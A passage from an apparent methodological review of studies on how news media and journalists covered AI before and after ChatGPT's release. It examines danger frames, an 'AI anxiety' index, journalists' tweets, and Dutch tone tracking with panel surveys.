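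Close reading can also reveal categories that researchers did not plan for. Roe and Perkins found 28 headlines about journalists' experiments with chatbots and 24 that were mainly jokes, together about 8% of their sample. Much of this is plainly novelty coverage, and a coding sheet that listed only benefits and risks would have had no category for it. Their distinction between dangers that might come and failures that have already happened is equally useful, because coverage could change greatly, from predicting catastrophe to reporting actual errors, while the total share of negative stories stayed the same.

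Single-period studies can also compare outlets well, because the outlets are all responding to the same events. Allaham and colleagues found that discrimination and toxic content came up in 36% of the articles reporting harms in right-leaning American outlets and in 25% of those in left-leaning ones. Their examples explain this surprising result, since right-leaning outlets complained that AI systems were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. The percentages alone could have suggested that the two sides shared a concern.

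Their comparisons between countries need more caution. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones. But the *Daily Maverick* published 72% of the South African articles and the *Jerusalem Post* 71% of the Israeli ones, so the gap may be mostly a difference between two newspapers.

Timing can also distort a comparison between newspapers within a single period. In Roe and Perkins's sample, half of the *Daily Star*'s headlines were about danger, compared with 32% of the *Guardian*'s. The *Star* published two-thirds of its headlines in April and May, while the *Guardian* published about half. If danger was a bigger theme in those months, part of the difference between the newspapers comes from when their headlines were published.

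A study of a single period can also become half of a longitudinal study if someone repeats it for another period. Vicsek and colleagues have published their coding scheme and data, so coders could apply the same 40 variables to articles from 2023 and 2024 in the same three newspapers and see whether those newspapers' coverage changed.

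## Comparisons of coverage before and after the launch

In a before-and-after study, one team applies the same measure to the same outlets in two periods, which gives a baseline that a study of a single period lacks. Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage in this way for the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release, and they published enough of their raw counts for others to check the result.

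They began with a ranking of the most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription. That left eight American, five British and five Indian sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, *Forbes* and the *Times of India*, but not the *New York Times*, which much earlier research relies on. They searched the 18 sites through Google for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning" and found 15,539 articles from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023. After removing duplicates, articles in other languages and pages that never mention AI in their main text, they had 5,846 articles containing 49,120 sentences about AI.

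The monthly average rose a little over sixfold, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, although the paper's abstract reports a tenfold increase. Even sixfold may be somewhat too high, since Ryazanov and colleagues mention signs that Google favours recent pages.

### How the frames were labelled

Until now, "frame" has meant the angle a story takes, but linguists also use the term *semantic frame* for a type of situation that a word evokes, with set roles. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a situation with roles for a speaker, a message and an addressee. FrameNet, a database compiled by linguists, lists such frames and the words that evoke them.

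Ryazanov and colleagues ran every sentence through LOME, a program trained on FrameNet. One of their examples is the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The labelling comes down to three decisions:

1. The word "warning" evokes a frame.
2. The frame is *Warning*.
3. "Artists" fills the role of speaker, and "against using AI-generated images" fills the role of topic.

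The program does the same for other words in the sentence, so most sentences have several frames. It identified 420,155 frames in the whole collection, an average of more than eight per sentence.

A program that scores tone would only count "warning" as a negative word. Frame labels also record who is warning and about what. In nearly 82% of the *Warning* frames, AI appeared in at least one of these roles, usually as part of the message or the topic. But the labels don't show whether AI is the danger. For example, the invented headline "AI system warns villagers of flood" presents AI as the rescuer and still evokes *Warning*.

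From the more frequent frames, the team picked 19 by hand that relate to danger, such as *Warning*, *Theft*, *Weapon* and *Killing*. None covers job loss, so a sentence saying that AI will replace copywriters counts only if it also contains a word such as "risk". The analysis also skips sentences that refer to AI only as "it" or "the technology". Both choices probably lead to an undercount of risk coverage, though they do so in both periods.

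### A rise in three frames

The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. Danger frames also grew as a share of all frames in sentences about AI, from 1.76% to 2.19%, an increase of about a quarter.

| Danger frame | Number before | Number after | Share of all frames before | Share of all frames after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Warning* | 37 | 845 | 0.08% | 0.23% |
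| *Risky situation* | 116 | 1,644 | 0.24% | 0.44% |
| *Being at risk* | 110 | 1,156 | 0.22% | 0.31% |
| *Predicament* | 98 | 452 | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| The other 15 together | 500 | 4,049 | 1.02% | 1.09% |
| All 19 | 861 | 8,146 | 1.76% | 2.19% |

Three frames, *Warning*, *Risky situation* and *Being at risk*, account for the entire net increase. The other 16 together stayed at about 1.2%. Journalists writing about AI therefore devoted a larger share of their coverage to people giving warnings and to risk itself, but not much more to attacks, weapons and killings.

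*Warning* rose most steeply, to three times its earlier share. Because there were only 37 cases before the launch, the true increase could be anywhere between about twofold and fourfold. Part of the rise comes from a general increase in reported speech, since journalists who quote more people will also report more warnings. *Statement*, the frame for words such as "said" and "reported", went from 2.5% to 3.5% of all frames, and *Leadership*, which covers chief executives and politicians, went from 0.6% to 1.1%. But *Statement* grew by less than 40% while *Warning* tripled, so the people in these stories must also have been warning more often.

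The two risk frames differ in whether the sentence names a potential victim. "Artists are in danger" evokes *Being at risk*, whereas "AI is dangerous" evokes *Risky situation*. *Risky situation* grew faster, and Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that talk of risk was becoming less specific about who might suffer. The words that evoke these frames include "safe" as well as "risk" and "harm", so some of the growth may come from talk about AI safety, which can reassure as well as alarm.

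*Predicament* fell, and the team could not explain why. Over four-fifths of its cases are the word "problem", and AI rarely fills one of its roles, so it may not belong on a list of dangers. Without it, the overall share would have risen slightly more, from 1.56% to 2.07%.

### Which dangers grew

Two coders, one with a background in computer science and the other in social science, independently read 400 sentences that contained a danger frame, 200 from each period, to determine whether AI was the danger or the remedy. The computer science coder judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The social science coder's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

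With these sample sizes, the margin of error on each increase is about plus or minus nine percentage points, so chance can't explain increases of 29 points or more. The coders agreed on about four sentences in five. Ryazanov and colleagues don't mention hiding the dates from the coders, and any sentence that named ChatGPT would have shown that it was published after the launch. A coder who expected more alarm after the launch might have coded some doubtful sentences to match, though it would take a great many of them to produce a near-doubling.

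Danger frames became about a quarter more common, while the proportion of danger sentences in which AI was the threat roughly doubled. Multiplying the two increases gives a rough estimate that AI as a threat took up 2.3 to 2.7 times as much of the writing about AI as before, most of which a count of danger words alone would have missed.

The coders also sorted the sentences by the kind of danger.

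| AI as a source of danger | First coder, before | First coder, after | Second coder, before | Second coder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad or unspecified dangers | 26 | 56 | 32 | 61 |
| Danger to humanity, such as extinction | 23 | 33 | 21 | 35 |
| Crime, other illegal acts and cheating | 9 | 17 | 4 | 16 |
| Lost jobs | 6 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 70 | 128 | 62 | 135 |

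Mentions of every kind of danger increased after the launch. Ryazanov and colleagues' counts suggest that broad or unspecified threats contributed more to the increase than particular misuses, such as AI-assisted fraud and abuse, although the paper names the misuses first. Unspecified danger accounts for 30 of the 58 additional sentences by the first coder's count and 29 of 73 by the second's, compared with 8 and 12 for crime and cheating. However, the coders judged each sentence on its own, so a sentence saying that experts fear the risks of AI would count as unspecified even if the next one explained that they meant fraud.

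Among sentences that presented AI as a threat, the share about danger to humanity fell from about a third before the launch to about a quarter afterwards, even though the collection runs up to the day after the statement on extinction risk. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can, held steady at around 1.9%. If the press became more alarmed, it was mostly about vaguer or more ordinary dangers than human extinction.

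Some kinds of stories also became relatively less common. Sentences in which AI helped against a danger, for example by detecting a disease or preventing a crime, fell from 54 to 30 in one coder's sample and from 57 to 24 in the other's. Sentences about military AI with no clear position for or against it fell from 14 to 3 and from 12 to 4. Stories about chatbots, which seldom involve protecting people from danger, may have crowded out these others even if journalists thought no less of medical AI in 2023 than in 2022.

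### Longer articles and different outlets

Articles contained about 7.5 sentences on AI before the launch and about 8.6 after it. An article with more sentences on AI is more likely to include at least one danger word, so the share of articles with a danger frame would rise even if the sentences were no more alarming.

Longer articles alone could explain over half of the increase in danger frames, if every sentence has the same chance of containing one, independently of the others. Of the earlier articles, 37.7% had a danger frame and 62.3% had none. For an article of 7.5 sentences to have a 62.3% chance of containing no danger frame, each sentence must have a 93.9% chance of containing none (0.939^7.5 ≈ 0.623). With the same chance per sentence, an article of 8.6 sentences has a 58% chance of containing none. About 42% of the later articles would therefore contain a danger frame, compared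 with the 44.8% that did.

The assumption is too strong because danger frames cluster in certain articles. Before the launch, articles that had any contained nearly three on average. An article about a deepfake lawsuit will mention danger repeatedly, while a few extra lines in a product review may not mention it at all. Longer articles would therefore have raised the share by less than calculated. More importantly, the second measure divides danger frames by all frames, and longer articles add to both, so length alone doesn't raise it. This measure still rose from 1.76% to 2.19%.

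Bunching weakens the statistical test that Ryazanov and colleagues used. They treated all 420,155 frames as separate pieces of evidence and reported odds of less than one in a thousand that chance had produced the increase. But frames in the same article tend to go together, so there is less evidence than they assumed. Even with only a quarter as much, the difference would be about three standard errors from zero, too far for chance to be a good explanation.

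A changed mix of outlets is harder to rule out, because the two periods cover the same outlets in different proportions. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection, and 3.5% of those from MSN, date from before the launch. All five Indian sites published very little about AI until December 2022 and then roughly ten times as much. *Forbes*, however, already had the most AI articles of any site before the launch, and BuzzFeed's output only tripled.

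Suppose, with invented figures, that a business site mentions danger in 30% of its AI articles and a news channel in 60%, in both periods. The business site publishes 100 articles in the first period and 600 in the second, while the channel goes from 5 to 200. The combined share of articles that mention danger rises from 31% to 37.5%, nearly as much as the real increase, although neither outlet's own share changes.

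Ryazanov and colleagues broke down the number of articles by outlet but not the share that mentioned danger, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the rise came from a change in the mix of outlets. The mix is unlikely to explain everything, because the outlets new to AI would have to differ enormously from those already covering it to double the proportion of danger sentences in which AI is the threat. But the seven-point rise in the share of articles mentioning danger is small enough that a breakdown by outlet could shrink it considerably.

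Readers who felt in 2023 that the news was suddenly full of warnings about AI were right, mainly because there was much more AI coverage. The number of articles with a danger frame rose from 50 a month to about 377. If their share had stayed at 37.7%, the 842 articles published each month would still have included about 317 of them. Roughly four-fifths of the increase therefore came from the growth in AI coverage, and only a fifth from the change in its content.

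### What the two periods leave open

AI was already getting a lot of news coverage in the six months before the launch. Several programs that turn written descriptions into pictures had appeared in the summer of 2022, and journalists were playing with them. Ryazanov and colleagues found signs of this in sentences that treat AI as a person. More than a fifth of the 190 such sentences from before the launch repeated one joke, in which an image program guesses how a celebrity will age or might have looked. The joke appeared in at most 17 of the 200 later sentences they sampled.

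Stories like these are novelty coverage of a different product, which makes the comparison harder to use as support for the popular account. Coverage may have seemed playful in 2022 and worried in 2023 partly because image programs were at their most novel in 2022, while the novelty of chatbots had peaked some months before the 2023 coverage. A comparison with 2021 might have given a different result.

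The change could also be part of a longer trend, since Nguyen and Hekman found that AI news was becoming more critical well before ChatGPT. The midpoints of the two periods are six months apart, so a steady rise of 1.2 percentage points a month, with no break at the launch, would produce the same seven-point increase in articles that mention danger. Such a trend can't explain the whole increase, because the share would grow by 14 points a year, and it could have kept up that rate for long only if it had started near zero. A slower rise may still explain some of the difference.

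The end date also matters. The later period includes the open letter calling for a pause and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and its average combines the months before and after them. If April and May supplied half of the later articles, the share with a danger frame could have stayed at 37.7% until the end of March and then jumped to 52%, and the average would still be 44.8%. In that case, the spring warnings would explain the increase, rather than the launch. Ryazanov and colleagues had the date of every article but did not report danger by month. Dubèl and colleagues, who followed Dutch coverage through 2023, found no clear sign of a panic.

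The study provides fairly good evidence that popular news sites presented AI as a danger more often in the six months after ChatGPT's release than in the six months before. It can't show whether stories about ChatGPT itself moved from novelty to risk, because there were none in the first period and the study doesn't divide the second into shorter intervals.

### An index of "AI anxiety"

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, studied the same twelve months but found more mixed results. They thought that sorting coverage into positive and negative missed the main problem, which was news that portrays AI as a kind of alien that acts on its own and is beyond human understanding. They called the feeling that such news conveys "AI anxiety" and tried to measure it in 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of five countries (the United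 States, the United Kingdom, Spain, France and Germany).

The team looked for features that might create this feeling. Some concern AI's role in the headline, such as whether AI is the one acting and whether the verb describes something only people do. Others, such as references to the future and pronouns that address the reader, are signs of uncertainty or of *clickbait*, headlines that withhold information to make people click. GPT-4o also checked each headline for dark scenarios, such as machines escaping human control or making people obsolete. Headlines that named few people, places or organisations scored higher, on the theory that concrete stories are less unsettling.

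*Principal component analysis* then condensed nine of these features into an index, in four steps:

1. Put all nine features on a common scale, so that a count of pronouns and a readability score become comparable.
2. Find the weighted sum of the features on which the headlines differ from one another the most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always win. This sum is the first component.
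3. Find further sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the ones before. Sanguinetti and Palomo kept three.
4. Add the three scores for each headline and convert the total to a scale from 0 to 10.

The method finds features that vary together, but it can't confirm that they reflect anxiety. These features had little in common, with a McDonald's omega, a measure of how consistently a set of items reflects one underlying thing, of only 0.587 even after the team had dropped five of them. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. An invented headline such as "Will ChatGPT write your wedding speech?" would probably score well above average because it is a question about the future, addresses the reader and has a chatbot doing a human job, yet it is novelty coverage that mentions no harm.

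The index rose by 10.59% overall after the launch, but it fell by 6.82% in the five national papers and rose by 61.41% in the five regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo link this difference to experience. Papers that had hardly covered AI before ChatGPT, such as the *Münchner Merkur* and the *Manchester Evening News*, suddenly published many times as much about it, presumably without reporters who knew the subject.

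That is a reasonable idea, but the combined regional increase of 61.41% is misleading. The index rose by 59.41% at *La Voz de Galicia*, 49.53% at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, 19.48% at the *Münchner Merkur* and 16.17% at the *Manchester Evening News*. The fifth regional paper, *Ouest-France*, published too few headlines to matter much. A combined increase can't normally be larger than every individual increase unless the mix of headlines has changed. *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the lowest anxiety score of all ten papers, published 79 of roughly 100 regional headlines before the launch but only about a third of them afterwards. This drop in its share would have raised the regional average even if no paper had changed its style.

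The individual increases remain, so regional papers changed in the direction that Sanguinetti and Palomo describe, only less dramatically. But the evidence even for these increases is thin, because each paper's baseline is only a handful of headlines. The number of headlines grew almost 38-fold at the *Münchner Merkur* and 27-fold at the *Manchester Evening News*.

Unlike most before-and-after studies, this one also has a monthly chart. Regional papers overtook national ones on the index in February 2023, and from March the index declined in both groups. Calls for a pause also began in March, and public warnings continued through May. Either headlines became calmer while the warnings multiplied, or the index measures something other than attention to risk. The second seems more likely given the index's components, since a sober report of a named scientist's warning could easily score lower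 than a teasing question about a chatbot.

The number of headlines grew every month, from 44 in November to 446 in May. Almost a third of the headlines published after the launch therefore came from May, which strongly affects any average for that period.

Sanguinetti and Palomo also scored the same headlines for tone. Positive sentiment fell by 26.46% and negative sentiment rose by 58.84%, but positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in both periods. The percentage rise in negative sentiment is large partly because it started low. The researchers had doubts about automated scoring of headlines, and asked whether one about using AI to detect breast cancer in the poorest women should count as positive or negative. Still, the shift in tone is in the same direction as the increase in danger frames on the 18 popular sites, and it comes from a largely different set of outlets in four languages.

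### Journalists on Twitter

In *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots*, Lewis, Markowitz and Bunquin (2024) concluded that journalists were optimistic about ChatGPT when it launched. They collected 959,380 tweets from 4,071 accounts belonging to journalists at 18 large American news organisations, from two months before the launch to two months after it. The study therefore ends in January 2023, well before the pause letter.

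A program called LIWC calculated what percentage of the words in each tweet appeared on its lists of emotional words. In the researchers' example, "I believe AI will be great for the world" scores 11.11% for positive emotion because one of its nine words, "great", expresses a positive emotion. LIWC also has broader lists for tone, which include words such as "birthday" that have pleasant associations without naming a feeling. The statistical model accounted for each journalist's usual scores, so that a cheerful journalist who tweeted more in December would not distort the comparison.

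After the launch, positive emotion and positive tone increased, negative tone decreased, and negative emotion showed no significant change. The differences are tiny. In an analysis that accounted for Google searches for ChatGPT, positive emotion rose by 0.127 percentage points, or about one extra word in every 800. With nearly a million tweets, even a difference that small is statistically significant.

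The main difficulty is that Lewis and colleagues included tweets on all subjects, not only those that mentioned AI, and in December 2022 most journalists were surely tweeting about other things most of the time. The two months before the launch included the American midterm elections and Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, which alarmed many journalists. The two months after it included Christmas and New Year. Journalists could therefore have become slightly more cheerful between the two periods for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

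The researchers tried to correct for the holidays by controlling for LIWC's list of religious words, which includes "Christmas" and "church", and the results held. But people also wish each other a happy new year, thank their colleagues and post pictures of their families, and little of that involves religious words. The increases in positive emotion and positive tone also held when the researchers controlled for how happy Twitter users in general were each day. This is better evidence that journalists differed from the public, although it doesn't connect the difference to AI. The end of an election campaign, for instance, probably affects the mood of political reporters more than that of most other people.

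The check against Google searches is the most puzzling. To rule out that journalists were only echoing public interest in ChatGPT, Lewis and colleagues controlled for searches and found that positive emotion was still higher after the launch. But if ChatGPT had caused the increase, one would expect positive emotion to grow as the chatbot became famous, and controlling for searches to remove part of the effect. Most of the pattern persisted, which is at least as compatible with a cause unrelated to ChatGPT. Negative emotion also became significantly higher after the launch in this analysis, which makes it harder to argue that coverage simply became more optimistic.

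Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their data show correlation, not causation. They also suggest that negative feelings might come later, once newsrooms had used the technology. This is close to the popular account, but two months of tweets cannot test it. A sharper test would track the wording of only those tweets that mention ChatGPT from week to week. Comparing the other tweets with those from the same four months a year earlier would show how much more cheerful journalists usually become between October and January.

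## Month-by-month tracking in the Dutch press

Dubèl and colleagues scored the tone of Dutch news towards ChatGPT for each month from January to October 2023. Because the before-and-after studies lack monthly scores, this study is the most direct test of whether coverage became more negative after ChatGPT's release. The researchers also surveyed Dutch adults four times over the same ten months to find out whether public opinion followed the news.

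They were looking for the early stages of a moral panic. They derived nine hypotheses from moral panic theory and preregistered the project, filing their plans publicly so that readers could compare them with the finished analysis.

| | In the news | Among the public | Effect of news on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | More articles over time | More people have heard of ChatGPT | People who see more coverage hear of it sooner |
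| Size of impact | ChatGPT's influence on society is described as larger | People expect a larger influence | Coverage that stresses influence raises expectations |
| Tone | Articles become more negative | Views become more negative | Negative coverage makes views more negative |

### Scoring tone towards a named target

The team searched eight national newspapers and three online outlets for every 2023 article that mentioned ChatGPT. They counted print and web editions separately, for a total of 17 outlets. After they removed duplicates and kept only articles from January to October, the period of the survey, 2,056 remained.

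Many programs score the tone of a whole article, but that score partly reflects how negative an outlet's news is in general. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to label the tone of 12,924 English-language articles from four regions. About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But about 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative, so the difference between regions was not specific to AI.

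Dubèl and colleagues measured only the tone towards ChatGPT itself, in these steps:

1. Find every sentence that names ChatGPT.
2. Translate those sentences into English by machine, because the program used in the next step was built for English.
3. Have a language model label each sentence's tone towards ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative.
4. For each article, subtract the share of negative sentences from the share of positive ones.
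5. Average the article scores for each outlet in each month.
6. Standardise the monthly averages within each outlet.
7. Test whether the standardised scores rise or fall over the ten months.

If an article names ChatGPT in eight sentences, three positive, one negative and four neutral, its score is 3/8 − 1/8 = 0.25, on a scale from −1 (every sentence negative) to 1 (every sentence positive). Sentences that don't name ChatGPT don't affect the score, even if they are alarming.

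The team standardised each outlet's monthly averages by subtracting its mean over the ten months and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much its scores usually vary from month to month. Suppose a newspaper averages 0.10 and a website averages −0.20, both with a standard deviation of 0.08. If their averages fall to 0.02 and −0.28 in May, both get a standardised score of −1. An outlet with usually negative coverage therefore can't lower the overall trend just by publishing more about ChatGPT, which rules out the kind of composition effect that complicates the comparison by Ryazanov and colleagues.

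Standardising gives an outlet with two articles in a month as much weight as one with fifty, even though an average of two articles varies more by chance. The scores measure only movement around each outlet's own mean, so they can't show whether Dutch coverage was favourable or unfavourable overall.

The 17 outlets could have produced 170 monthly scores over ten months, but some published nothing about ChatGPT in some months, which left 165. Dubèl and colleagues fitted a straight line to these scores, and also a quadratic curve, which adds the square of the month and so can rise and then fall. The slope of the line is in standard deviations per month. It would have been about −0.33 if every outlet's tone had fallen by the same amount each month with no other variation.

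### How reliable the labels are

Tone towards a target is harder to detect in news than in most other writing. A customer will call a camera awesome, whereas a reporter usually describes what someone did and leaves readers to judge. Hamborg, Donnay and Gipp (2021), in *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles*, tested several language models on 701 sentences from political news. The best had an average recall of 69.8%, which is the share of positive, neutral and negative sentences it identified correctly, with each group counted equally. Similar models reached 76% to 82% on tweets and product reviews. In 40% of the errors the researchers examined, the model had detected a tone that was directed at something else. In the invented sentence "Teachers praise pupils who refuse to use ChatGPT", for example, a model might mistake the praise for the pupils as praise for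 ChatGPT.

The Dutch study used a newer model that was not trained on news. The model's developer, yangheng, says in *DeBERTa for aspect-based sentiment analysis* that it was trained on tweets and on reviews of laptops, restaurants, televisions and T-shirts.

Dubèl and colleagues checked the model's labels by having one person code 100 random sentences. Agreement with the model was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is good for such a difficult task. Hamborg and colleagues found that their individual human coders matched the majority label only 73% of the time. But 100 sentences over ten months is about ten a month, too few to show whether the model made more mistakes in some months than in others. If it labelled January's jokes more accurately than May's policy reports, the difference could create a false trend or hide a real one.

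Translation adds further errors. Dutch people say that someone who has been found out "fell through the basket", and a program that translated this literally would probably miss the criticism when the phrase was used about a chatbot. Such errors are likely to be about as common in October as in January, so they are more likely to obscure a real trend than to create a false one.

### Calmer wording and no souring

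| Measure | Change per month, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | −0.05 | 0.048 |
| Net tone towards ChatGPT | about 0 | 0.885 |
| Share of negative sentences | −0.07 | 0.005 |
| Share of neutral sentences | +0.07 | 0.007 |
| Size of impact, from strength of tone | −0.01 | 0.578 |
| Size of impact, from strong and weak words | +0.02 | 0.337 |

Net tone, which the team had chosen in advance to test whether coverage became more negative, showed no trend. The ten months included the letter calling for a pause, Italy's ban, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the statement on extinction, so Dutch journalists had several occasions to turn against ChatGPT.

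The share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones grew. Both results come from exploratory tests, which the team had not planned as tests of a hypothesis. They are also not independent, because when the negative share falls, another share must rise. The change was small, with time accounting for only about 4% or 5% of the variation in the negative share.

If negative sentences became rarer and positive ones held steady, net tone should have improved. It didn't, which suggests that positive sentences also became somewhat rarer, though not by enough for the test to detect. The wording about ChatGPT would then have lost some praise as well as some criticism, which is closer to the cooling that Felix Simon expected than to the popular account, in which criticism replaces praise.

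The number of articles rose and then fell. The straight line and the curve together imply a peak around May, if the one coefficient that Dubèl and colleagues report for the curve is the one for the month. Coverage then increased again late in the year. Their collection for all of 2023 held 2,613 articles after they removed duplicates, 557 of them from November and December. That is about 280 a month, compared with about 206 a month from January to October. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman that November, which may explain part of the rebound. The team left out the November and December articles because they fell outside the survey period, so their tone remains unmeasured.

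Neither measure of how large an impact the news ascribed to ChatGPT showed a linear trend. One recorded how far an article's net tone was from zero in either direction, on the theory that journalists write more emotively about things they consider important. This is a rough proxy, because an article that is half praise and half condemnation scores zero, the same as a neutral one. The other measure subtracted the share of "weak" words in the sentences about ChatGPT from the share of "strong" ones, using a dictionary of 755 weak and 1,902 strong words. Weak words became less common, which might mean that journalists described ChatGPT as more powerful, but strong words showed no consistent pattern. Dubèl and colleagues call both measures novel and say that better ones are needed.

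### How risk coverage could grow while tone stayed flat

Sentences about ChatGPT are only part of an article's coverage of AI. Suppose that in January every article mentioning ChatGPT is about the chatbot itself, and that by June half of them are about scientists who fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Each of these new articles mentions ChatGPT once, as the chatbot that started the AI boom. Risk coverage would have grown from none of the articles to half of them, but the scoring program would rate the new articles as neutral towards ChatGPT, or even positive.

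Such a change would also make neutral sentences more common and negative ones rarer, which is what Dubèl and colleagues found. Their search accepted any article that mentioned ChatGPT, and passing mentions probably multiply as a product becomes familiar. The calmer wording may therefore come from a changed mix of articles within each outlet, which standardising by outlet does not correct for. The rise in danger language that Ryazanov and colleagues found at English-language sites concerned AI in general, so a similar rise could have happened in the Netherlands without affecting this measure. Counting the Dutch articles whose main point was harm would settle the question, but the study did not do this.

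The test could also have missed a modest decline in tone towards ChatGPT itself. The slopes and p-values in the table imply a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations a month in either direction, so net tone could have fallen by nearly half a standard deviation over the nine monthly steps from January to October without the test detecting it. The real margin is probably wider because the 165 scores are not independent. All the outlets were reacting to the same events, and a newspaper and its website share reporters. The study has only ten months from which to estimate a change over time.

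The starting date is a more serious limitation for testing the popular account, because the series begins a month after the launch and misses the first stories about ChatGPT, when novelty should have been at its height. If Dutch journalists were delighted in December and had settled into a mixed tone by January, a series that starts in January would be flat. Public attitudes to AI seem to have followed a similar pattern. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which draws on yearly surveys in 32 countries, describes a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change since.

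Even if coverage had already become more negative by January, that would support only part of the popular account. Most of the famous warnings came in the spring of 2023, and Dutch coverage of ChatGPT did not become measurably more negative in response.

### Whether opinion followed the news

The University of Amsterdam's school of communication research (ASCoR, 2023) included questions on ChatGPT in a six-wave panel survey on communication in times of crisis. Dubèl and colleagues used the answers to these questions from the second to the fifth wave. A panel survey asks the same people the same questions each time, so it can show individuals changing their minds.

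| Wave | Fieldwork in 2023 | People | Had heard of ChatGPT | Expected size of impact (1 to 7) | Expected effect on society (1 worse, 7 better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | January–February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| 3 | March–April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| 4 | July–August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| 5 | September–October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

Many people dropped out of the panel. Bomm, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) used the same panel in *The Structure and Correlates of Societal Threat Perceptions* and found that those who left did not differ meaningfully from those who stayed in their politics, their news habits or how threatened they felt by issues such as crime and climate change, so dropouts are less likely to have distorted the results. However, people who are repeatedly asked about ChatGPT may hear of it partly through the survey itself.

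Dubèl and colleagues report that people's views became slightly more positive over time and that they came to expect a somewhat smaller impact. The averages in the table show a different pattern. Views of ChatGPT's effect on society worsened between the first two of the four waves, then recovered to where they had started. The expected size of its impact jumped between the same two waves, then stayed roughly level and ended higher than it began. The discrepancy probably arises because the statistical model predicts each answer from the same person's previous one. It therefore has no prediction for the first wave, so a dip followed by a recovery looks like an improvement.

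The dip in March and April roughly coincides with the letter calling for a pause and with Italy's ban, but the respondents had also changed. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT got these questions, and by then that included many who had not heard of it in January. They may have been warier of new technology from the start.

In all four waves, the average view was on the negative side of the scale's midpoint of 4. *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet?* (Azrout, van Berlo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier article by the same team and a colleague, drew on the same survey project and described the impact people expected as large and negative. The later article describes perceptions as neither particularly strong nor negative. Dutch adults were thus mildly pessimistic about ChatGPT throughout 2023, but there is little sign that they became more so.

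To link opinion to the news, the team estimated how much coverage each person had probably seen in the four weeks before each wave. For each outlet, they multiplied the number of days a week the person used it by the number of articles it had published about ChatGPT and by the tone of those articles. For example, if someone read a newspaper five days a week, and it published ten articles in which 20% of the sentences about ChatGPT were negative, that added 5 × 10 × 0.2 = 10 to their exposure to negative news. A website they visited twice a week, with 20 articles and a negative share of 10%, would add another 4.

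Greater exposure to coverage made people more likely to learn of ChatGPT. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the model predicts that 45% of people with low exposure would learn of it by the next survey wave, compared with 54% of people with high exposure. The tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse.

This doesn't show that tone has no influence. The team asked about news habits only in the first wave and could not know which articles anyone had read. Heavy news users also had high exposure to positive, neutral and negative sentences, so the effect of one kind is hard to separate from the others. And because tone changed so little, opinion had little change to respond to. An experiment gives the finding some independent support. In *Generative AI and Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues showed 658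 Dutch participants differently framed articles about AI-made disinformation. They expected the alarming version to make readers less certain about what is true, but it did not.

### Explanations for the missing panic

The absence of a panic, in public opinion as well as in the news, surprised Dubèl and colleagues, who offer three explanations.

ChatGPT may differ from the technologies that set off earlier panics, which were mostly about harm to vulnerable groups, especially children. In 2023, chatbots seemed instead to threaten the jobs of highly skilled workers. Moral panic theory would then need to account for who uses a technology and whom it affects.

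Alternatively, societies may have become better at coping with new technology. Politicians may regulate earlier, and journalists may report less dramatically. The team sees the growth in neutral sentences as a possible sign of this and suggests that moral panic theory may no longer fit current debates about technology. Ten months of coverage of one product in one country is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially if most of the neutral sentences only mention ChatGPT in passing.

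The panic may also not have happened yet. Dubèl and colleagues think it could still form once children use chatbots widely and the effects on them become apparent. *AlgoSoc AI Opinion Monitor*, by Votta and de León, presents data on Dutch opinion from five surveys of about 4,000 people each, carried out between March 2024 and May 2026. To follow the press as well, someone would have to score later articles the way Dubèl and colleagues did, starting with the 557 from November and December 2023 that they had already collected.

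## Topics and tone in large international collections

The Dutch study covered one country and began a month after the launch. Other teams have built much larger collections, most covering many countries. The largest contains 293,729 articles from mainstream outlets. That is too many to read, so researchers use programs to sort the articles by topic and score their tone.

### How articles become topic shares

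Topic models group documents by shared words or meanings, without categories fixed in advance. An older kind, *latent Dirichlet allocation* (LDA), uses only words. It treats a topic as a set of words that tend to occur together, and an article as a mixture of topics. Suppose an article is 60% education and 40% regulation, and "ban" makes up 1% of the words in the education topic and 4% of those in the regulation topic. The predicted share of "ban" in the article is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2%. The program starts with random topics and mixtures and adjusts both until the predicted word shares match the real ones as closely as possible. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) used LDA on the technology press.

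A newer method, *BERTopic*, compares meanings:

1. A language model turns each article into a long list of numbers, so that articles with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A second program shortens the lists while keeping similar articles close together.
3. A third program groups neighbouring articles into clusters.
4. For each cluster, the software lists the words that are common there and rare elsewhere, which helps researchers to name it.

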